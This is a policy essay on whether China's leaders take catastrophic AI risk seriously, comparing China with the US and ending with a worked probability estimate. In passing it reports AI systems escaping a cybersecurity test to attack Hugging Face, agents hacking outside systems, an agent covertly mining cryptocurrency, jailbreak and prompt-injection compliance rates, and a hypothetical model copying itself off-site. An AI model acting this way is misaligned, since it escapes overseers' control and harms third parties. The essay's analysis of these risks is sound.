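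Puel (2026) similarly argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* that China's race for AI is inseparable from the need to keep the Party in control. Chen's fear is political, but that doesn't rule out a fear of losing control of AI, because an AI system that nobody can stop would threaten the Party's power in a way that no dissident could.

The Party press became more explicit after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A commentary on the website of *Qiushi* compared the models to a student who leaves the examination hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers. It also explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paperclips because nobody gave it another goal. The writer concluded that more and more people regard loss of control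 as a real risk rather than science fiction.

The same writer argued that hundreds or thousands of small actions by an AI may produce an unsafe result even if every sentence it writes is safe. That point is awkward for Chinese regulators, who spend most of their effort on what chatbots say. The writer proposed limits on what AI agents may decide, records of what they do, and guardrails from the leading companies, but opposed any refusal to develop AI. The writer also blamed the incident on America's lack of attention to safety. That accusation is weak evidence that the Party was worried, because a propagandist would have wanted to make it either way.

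*Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November. According to the AI safety writer jacquesthibs (2026), it warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, the jacquesthibs piece, quotes Sheehan calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article contained no call to slow down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

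Ten days later Fu Xiaoqiang, who runs a research institute linked to the intelligence services, wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that "technology runs ahead and institutions lag behind". Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he wanted officials to prepare for the worst and legislators to write AI laws faster. But the AI dangers he named were deepfakes, manipulation and biased algorithms. His main proposal was a national network that would use AI to watch for threats in real time. This would presumably also give the security services more work.

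Not all state media sound worried. In late November, the Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* ridiculed an American article that had predicted a Chinese panic over AI. The newspaper called Chinese discussion "more clear-eyed" and said China already had robust safety measures. But it didn't deny that AI is dangerous, and a newspaper written partly for foreigners would hardly admit to panic just after an American article had predicted it.

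### The scientists who warned first

Concern about loss of control began with scientists. Gao Wen's 2021 paper covered both the danger and technical countermeasures. The Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee published its norm on human control the same year.

Xue Lan, the committee's chair, co-wrote the 2023 paper by Yao and others on human extinction, which also called for large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xi later adopted the committee's phrase in his Global AI Governance Initiative, so at least one official statement seems to have started with people who took extreme risks seriously.

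Chinese scientists disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. At the Shanghai conference in 2024, Gao called general AI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, wanted researchers to shift urgently towards safety. In 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In late 2026, according to the Russian news site Sia.ru, Gao wanted regulators to focus on making AI systems reliable and trustworthy.

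Zeng Yi has taken the strongest position. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. He also signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. In his interview with People's Daily (2026), he doubted that the usual way of training models to behave, which relies on people rating their answers, would work on superintelligence. Nobody has yet found the replacement that would be needed. He warned that haste could lead humanity down a path it can't reverse, and his interviewer remarked that some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence at full speed.

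Foreign and Chinese scientists have also issued joint warnings. A group that included Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, agreed on red lines for AI developers in Beijing in March 2024. They met again in London in April 2026, with Yoshua Bengio and others. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, they warned in a statement that within a year, groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some of the cyberattacks that only states can carry out now.

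Zeng and Yao have risked more than diplomats do by arguing for slower or more cautious work in a country whose leaders want to catch up. State newspapers still print Zeng's views, which is modest evidence against the claim that China dismisses catastrophic AI risk.

### A safety association without enforcement powers

After the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced models. China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared publicly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its founders brought together existing universities and laboratories rather than building a new agency. MIRI lists Yao, Xue and Zeng among the association's leaders, so it gives some of China's most worried scientists a place with official support.

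The association has mostly represented China in international discussions. No Chinese law requires developers to submit models to it or lets it stop a release. Sheehan had suggested in 2024 that creating a body with real powers would be a stronger sign of concern than more statements. He had also suggested that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance, and a loose association may have been the easiest option for all of them to accept. A government that wanted only a seat at international meetings would have set up a similar body, though it might have chosen leaders who warned less about AI's dangers.

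### Talking to Washington

China gave up little by signing the Bletchley Declaration, where Wu Zhaohui represented it, or by agreeing with Biden on nuclear weapons. The talks of 2026 could require more of it. In May, Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed a few days later, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said then that he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Progress was slow, and in September officials discussed AI during trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described in the usual diplomatic terms as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

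Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the talks will focus on superintelligence. On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to warn each other quickly about serious incidents and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

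After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent added that both wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs points out that China's account of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so most of what outsiders know about these promises comes from the American side.

The incident channel could be a good test of China's sincerity. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would qualify. The disclosure rule that the planning official Wang Ruomeng has promised would meet Triolo's first condition if it became law. But admitting through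 the channel that a Chinese model had broken into an American hospital's computers would be harder for China than setting the channel up, and there is no public record of either country using it.

### What China has not required

China hasn't used its power over chatbot releases to require tests for catastrophic capabilities, such as a model's ability to help produce a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack, copy itself to other computers or deceive its testers. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at Eurasia Group, tells DigiChina that China emphasizes the safety of applications and imposes only "modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose models that companies build products on.

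Lu thinks Chinese officials gave such models little attention while China's lagged behind American ones, and that this is changing now that China has nearly caught up. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release. If they are right, the gap may close soon. If China doesn't adopt the testing rules even with its models at the frontier, its earlier lag will be a less convincing explanation for the gap.

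Chinese companies have also published less about safety than the leading American ones. In May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a policy stating which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Zhipu missed the deadline. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate list of safety promises drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. No outside body enforces either set of promises.

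The best Chinese counterexample comes from a state-backed laboratory rather than a company. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with warning thresholds and red lines. The laboratory also tested leading Chinese and foreign models for abilities such as cyberattack, self-replication and deception, and reported that none had crossed a red line. So Chinese researchers already know how to run these tests, and the government could require them without waiting for new ones to be developed.

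### How Chinese developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 33 indicators from public documents and a company questionnaire. Independent experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, and plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The December edition used a similar method and added Alibaba.

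| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| Zhipu | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− (0.98) |

The Chinese companies did badly, but by December Zhipu had a slightly higher score than Meta, and DeepSeek was close behind. The big gap was between three companies and everyone else. Companies also score higher on the index if they publish policies about themselves. The institute acknowledged that this is less common in Chinese business culture and that Chinese companies rely more on government regulation. A company that tested carefully but told only its regulator would get a poor grade, as would one that hadn't tested at all.

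Tests of the models avoid that problem. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training), compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work.

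The testers work for a department that wants customers to buy American AI, and their press release was open about this, but a gap of 94 to 8 is too large to explain by bias alone. The gap is evidence about misuse more than loss of control, since a model that anyone can persuade to help with a crime has not escaped human control. Better refusals would also offer limited protection, because DeepSeek lets people download its models and change them.

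Chinese laboratories are moving towards the kind of system Gao warned about. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to expect general AI but not to take superintelligence seriously yet. A company with that view might see self-training as an ordinary way to save researchers' time.

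### The argument from accidents

Some people doubt that these statements matter, because China has handled many other dangers badly. In 1975, the Banqiao dam and dozens of other dams failed during a typhoon. Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to more than 200,000, and the government kept its figure secret for three decades. During the SARS outbreak, a military surgeon told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had many more SARS patients than the health ministry admitted. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues.

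The Wenzhou rail crash of July 2011 is a closer parallel to AI, because it involved a new technology that China was proud of and had built very quickly. Lightning damaged the signalling equipment, which then wrongly showed a clear track. One high-speed train ran into another, killing forty people. Workers broke up and buried some of the wrecked carriages almost at once, and censors told newspapers not to investigate.

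In each case, local officials wanted promotion, so they delayed bad news. Censors kept the press from reporting it, the leadership found out late, and engineers elsewhere didn't learn from the mistake. An AI laboratory could fail in the same way. Suppose an engineer found that a model had copied itself onto an outside server. If her managers feared the local government and the local government feared Beijing, the model might have days to spread before anyone with enough authority heard about it.

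Defenders of China's record can reply that it often corrects its mistakes. Government investigators blamed the Wenzhou train crash on bad signal design and poor management, and officials lowered the top speed of the fastest trains. China has since built the world's largest high-speed network without another crash on that scale. Its airlines had a poor safety record in the 1990s but went almost 12 years, from 2010 to 2022, without a major fatal crash. These improvements depended on strict regulators and on copying foreign safety methods, and China could use both for AI.

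The reply is good but incomplete. After a China Eastern airliner crashed in 2022, killing all 132 people on board, the regulator declined to release its findings, saying they might endanger national security. So China can become much safer without becoming more open. A country can also learn from one train or plane crash before the next, but if an AI system escaped control permanently, there might be nobody in a position to learn from it.

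*Let It Flow* (2025) is also some evidence that Chinese AI researchers don't always hide failures. In it, a team linked to Alibaba voluntarily reported that an AI agent it was training had, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The company's own firewall caught it. The incident was small, and researchers gain credit for interesting findings, so it doesn't show that a company would report something that had hurt people.

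These cases are weak evidence about whether China's leaders believe in catastrophic AI risk. The officials who hid SARS did so partly because they knew it was dangerous. Once the leadership accepted that COVID-19 was spreading, it locked down Wuhan and then restricted the whole country for nearly three years at great economic cost. The restrictions were often cruel and badly run, and the leadership ended them abruptly, but a government indifferent to mass death wouldn't have imposed them.

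Banqiao is a partial exception, because an engineer had warned that dams in the region needed more sluice gates and his superiors overruled him. Ignoring a warning before an accident is closer to dismissing the risk than concealing the accident afterwards is. If Chinese officials ignored a laboratory's own tests showing that a model was uncontrollable, that would also be evidence of dismissal. No such case is public, but so little is disclosed that one could have happened without becoming known.

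The accidents are therefore fairly strong evidence of mismanagement but very weak evidence that China dismisses catastrophic AI risk. Someone persuaded by them should worry more about how quickly leaders in Beijing would hear bad news than about another reassuring speech.

### Are the warnings just diplomacy?

Xi delivered his Shanghai speech to foreign guests while launching a new international AI organisation and offering help to poorer countries, so he had good reason to sound responsible. Lu thinks Chinese leaders have more incentive to show that they share foreign concerns now that their companies compete for customers abroad, and she leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The same doubt about motive applies to the Global AI Governance Initiative, Ding's remarks at Davos and the Bletchley signature.

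Diplomatic posturing is a weaker explanation for what the Party tells its own members. The Third Plenum decision instructs Chinese officials, and provincial cadres are more likely than foreign customers to read *Qiushi* and the Party School's newspaper. China wouldn't need to publish an article for Party theorists about AI threatening human survival just to strike a diplomatic pose. These texts could have other purposes, such as winning powers for the security services or embarrassing the Americans, but they would achieve them only if readers found the danger believable.

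Diplomacy can also make China seem less worried than it is. In September 2026, the Foreign Ministry complained about "fearmongering" within days of Chen Yixin's warning to the Party about runaway AI. If foreigners discount Xi's speech because it was meant for them, they should discount the complaint for the same reason.

Together, the statements make it unlikely that China dismisses the risk outright, because they come from many parts of the system over many years, and some are in documents meant for the Party. They fit much better with the view that China ranks the risk below development, since nearly every official who mentions losing control also insists that development must continue.

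Beijing could settle more of the doubt by making sacrifices that an indifferent government would not make. The clearest would be to hold back a leading Chinese model in the middle of the race because it had failed a test for dangerous abilities. Extending the rules to models that companies use only internally would also be a sacrifice, because it would slow the research Beijing most wants to speed up. Letting independent testers examine a model and publish bad results would be another.

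Limits on releasing model weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model, would be harder to interpret. China has gained a lot of influence by giving its models away, and Schaefer reads Xi's speech as a sign that he isn't ready to stop. Stopping would mean giving up some of that influence. But Arcesati notes that Beijing also worries about foreigners acquiring Chinese know-how, and a ban could address that worry just as well. Limits would be convincing evidence only if officials restricted the models that failed safety tests and continued to release the ones that passed.

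## Would the same evidence show that the United States dismisses the risk?

If these four kinds of evidence show that China is indifferent to the risk, they should show the same about the United States, and an analyst in Beijing could make that case. American leaders promise to win the AI race, the Pentagon hires the leading laboratories, companies invest heavily in data centres, and government agencies use AI for surveillance. Each country sees the other as the problem, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

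### Talk of winning

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. Vance's remark is more direct than the Chinese slogan because it explicitly mentions AI safety.

That July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. Trump's opening statement called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, which comes close to saying that falling behind is itself the danger. But the Action Plan also acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood, and it recommends research on interpretability and control, as well as government testing of models for national security risks. The State Council similarly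 included promises about safety in its 2017 plan for leading the world in AI.

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, several heads of American AI companies asked for a slowdown, but Trump refused. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September he accepted that some regulation was needed but said that winning would help to address the risks. This subordinates the risks to winning, and Gao Wen might have said something similar. The next day Trump went further. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him telling a conference by telephone that the fears were "a hoax" and that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". If Xi had said this, many Western observers would have taken it as conclusive evidence of what China believes.

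Two weeks later Trump promised to "never stifle" AI. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI* reports that he described a race with a winner, a loser and no second place, and explained his reluctance to cooperate with China by asking, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

### Contracts, money and surveillance

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined ceiling of $800 million is higher than the $535.5 million in disclosed prices that CSET found in two years of PLA notices. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling and the Chinese total leaves out secret contracts. In June 2025 the US Army had made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir lieutenant colonels in its reserve. If the PLA had done this with Alibaba executives, American officials would surely have cited it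 as military-civil fusion, a term that Chinese scholars already use for the American system.

America also spends more than China. The companies that met Trump at the White House in September 2026 are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But American totals can be as inflated as those of Chinese guidance funds. When Trump announced Stargate, a planned $500 billion data centre project, in January 2025, Elon Musk replied that the companies behind it didn't have the money.

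American surveillance is the weakest of the four parallels. Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting millions of Americans' phone records. In 2025 the immigration service agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for software to help choose whom to deport and to track who had left. These programmes can do serious harm, but they are not comparable with what the police did in Xinjiang. Someone who infers indifference to AI risk from deliberate cruelty therefore has a much stronger case against China, though the inference is weak for either country.

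### Two presidents, similar indicators

The American record can be tested in a way that China's can't, because the presidency changed parties in January 2025. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Under Biden and then Trump, the Pentagon tried to field thousands of autonomous drones, companies rapidly increased their spending on AI, and the intelligence agencies collected communications on a huge scale. An analyst who looked only at military projects, spending and surveillance would have had trouble telling which president was more worried about AI. The official language did change, most clearly on AI safety itself. This is a reason to give Chinese statements about loss of control more weight than Chinese procurement.

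Jake Sullivan defended the chip restrictions under Biden and also takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) warns that terrorists could use AI to make new bioweapons and that a misaligned system could threaten "grievous harm to humanity". He also says that the 2024 statement on keeping nuclear decisions in human hands took more than a year to negotiate. China was suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. If he is right, agreeing was a little harder for Beijing diplomatically than the text suggests, though Sullivan has an interest in presenting his own agreement as hard won.

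### What Washington has done about the danger

Trump's administration has also acted on the risks that he mocked. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models for dangers that include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The companies also promised controls to stop models from hacking into systems.

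The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the one-page text deliberately light-touch and sums up its terms as "police yourselves". A government that dismissed the risk might have signed it to quiet the companies and the public. But officials have since added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by the end of the year, and aimed for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. If the auditors publish embarrassing findings that lead a company to delay a model, the accord will be much better evidence of concern than it is now.

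Trump also created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

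The administration came closer to a real sacrifice in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that officials were still debating how to release two of Anthropic's most capable models because of worries about safety and national security. A new Chinese model was drawing praise at the time for matching some American ones, so delay had an obvious downside.

By November, Trump sounded less sure. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told reporters, "Problem is, it may be too super" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He gave no details of the promised guardrails.

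China doesn't require tests for biological and chemical weapons capabilities, and the United States has nearly the same gap. Congress was still divided and inactive on AI regulation in September, and the monitoring promised in the accord is voluntary. California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests. Many Americans worry about AI, and their country has still left this gap open, so the gap in China, which at first looked like slight evidence of dismissal, is even weaker evidence than it seemed. China has less excuse, though, because its regulators already review public models before release.

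### Where the comparison fails

American courts can restrain the government. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and under a 2024 settlement the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. People the Xinjiang platform misidentified had no independent court to go to.

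An American AI company can also refuse the military publicly and challenge the Pentagon in court, though the government may punish the company for refusing. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Even voluntary promises can matter in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that commitments like the accord can shape what people later consider reasonable conduct, including by companies that never signed. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He meant this as an accusation, since he thought their call for a slowdown was partly self-interested. But the threat of liability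 also encourages caution, and Chinese companies have less reason to fear it.

Journalists and voters also add pressure. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A Chinese newspaper could hardly publish a similar investigation of a laboratory the Party valued. In the November 2026 elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. But this pressure often comes late. The public learned of the OpenAI warnings only after the hacking.

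The other difference is who directs AI development. Sullivan notes that competing private companies drive it in the United States. The president can call the danger a hoax while executives act on it, as OpenAI did in late September when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A similar sacrifice by Beijing would be convincing evidence that it takes the risk seriously, but because a company made this one, it is weak evidence of what the American government believes. The contrast with China is smaller than it looks, because Chinese companies also do most of their country's AI spending, and Trump has said he won't allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

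Most of these differences concern mismanagement. Outsiders are more likely to discover an American accident, and someone can sue over it. The differences also affect what we can infer from a lack of reports. If no American laboratory were known to have ignored a frightening test result, that would be fairly good evidence that none had done so, but the same lack of reports in China would be much weaker evidence.

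### Putting numbers on the test

Some invented numbers can show how much the case against China depends on counting the four facts separately. The calculation compares the claim that a government dismisses catastrophic AI risk with the claim that it takes the risk seriously, perhaps while ranking it below development. The odds start at 1 to 1. For each new fact, they are multiplied by the fact's estimated probability under the first claim divided by its estimated probability under the second.

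Suppose each of the four facts is weak evidence, only 1.5 times as likely if the government dismisses the risk as if it doesn't. Suppose also that the facts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the government dismisses the risk, learning one fact doesn't make the others more or less likely. If we start with a 50 percent probability of dismissal, the four facts together raise the odds to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 84 percent.

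But the facts are connected. Suppose a government that dismisses the risk has a 90 percent chance of wanting to lead the world in AI, and a government that takes it seriously has a 60 percent chance. Suppose too that all four facts are true of every government with this ambition and of no others. The first fact then establishes the ambition and moves the odds of dismissal from even to 1.5 to 1 (0.9 divided by 0.6), a probability of 60 percent. The other three don't change that probability, because they are true of any government with the ambition.

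A public warning about loss of control from the country's leader, such as Xi's in July 2026, would lower the probability of dismissal. Suppose a leader who took the risk seriously would give such a warning with probability 0.8, and a leader who dismissed the risk with probability 0.3. Multiplying the odds of dismissal, 1.5 to 1, by 0.3/0.8 gives 0.56 to 1, or a probability of 36 percent. If such a warning commits a leader to little, one who dismissed the risk might give it with probability 0.6, and the probability of dismissal would fall only to 53 percent.

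| How we count the four facts | No warning | Warning, 0.3 against 0.8 | Cheap warning, 0.6 against 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As four independent facts | 84% | 65% | 79% |
| As one fact | 60% | 36% | 53% |

Even someone who finds Xi's speech fairly convincing will think China probably dismisses the risk if they count the facts four times, but if they count them once, they will think it about as likely as not, or less likely.

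### Which numbers to dispute

Drexel and Kelley would probably reject the even starting odds because of China's history of rushed projects and hidden disasters. If we count the facts once and use the stronger warning, starting odds of 3 to 1 in favour of dismissal give a 63 percent probability of dismissal, and starting odds of 3 to 1 against give 16 percent. But anyone who uses that history to set the odds should explain why it bears on what China's leaders believe.

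The figure of 1.5 overstates the evidence against China. A government worried about AI would have been about as likely as one that dismissed the risk to put up cameras in Xinjiang or to want the best engineers for its army. With a ratio of 1.1 for each fact, even four independent facts would raise the probability only to 59 percent.

Treating all four facts as having one cause is also slightly wrong, because the surveillance owes less to China's wish to lead in AI than to the Party's wish to control its citizens. If we count surveillance separately and keep the ratio of 1.5, the four facts count as two separate pieces of evidence, and the probability before any warning is 69 percent.

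The estimates for the warning are the hardest to settle. The 0.3 is based on the assumption that a leader who thought loss of control was a fantasy would usually not mention it. Critics who suspect that China's safety diplomacy is for show would choose 0.6 or higher. They could cite the Chinese scholar Dong (2025), who argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that governments and companies define AI's dangers in ways that serve their own interests, and that China's talk of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. If so, a government could gain from warning about AI whether or not it was afraid. Dong doesn't conclude that the dangers are unreal, and she applies the same suspicion to American talk of existential risk.

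If a worried leader would have given a warning like Xi's with probability 0.8, he would have stayed silent with probability 0.2, while one who dismissed the risk would have stayed silent with probability 0.7. If Xi had given no warning, the same estimates would have put the probability that he dismissed the risk at 84 percent. If that seems too high, perhaps because a worried leader might have preferred to keep quiet while China was catching up, then the 0.8 should be lower, which makes the speech less reassuring.

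Chinese warnings can also have a common cause. Once Xi has spoken, officials and Party journals have reason to repeat him whatever they think. If four warnings were independent, and each had a probability of 0.3 if China dismisses the risk and 0.8 if it doesn't, they would lower the probability of dismissal to about 3 percent. Chen Yixin's article for the Party and Zeng Yi's early warnings are more independent of Xi's speech than a newspaper commentary published the week after it.

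The same calculation for the United States also gives 60 percent when the four facts are counted once. Trump's calling the danger a hoax raises the figure to 75 percent if a president who dismisses the danger is twice as likely to say that as one who doesn't. Trump's defenders could answer that he was reassuring investors or bargaining with the companies, and that his task force and his November remark show more concern. That may be right, but anyone who gives this answer is judging the American government by what it does about AI's dangers, and should judge China's the same way.
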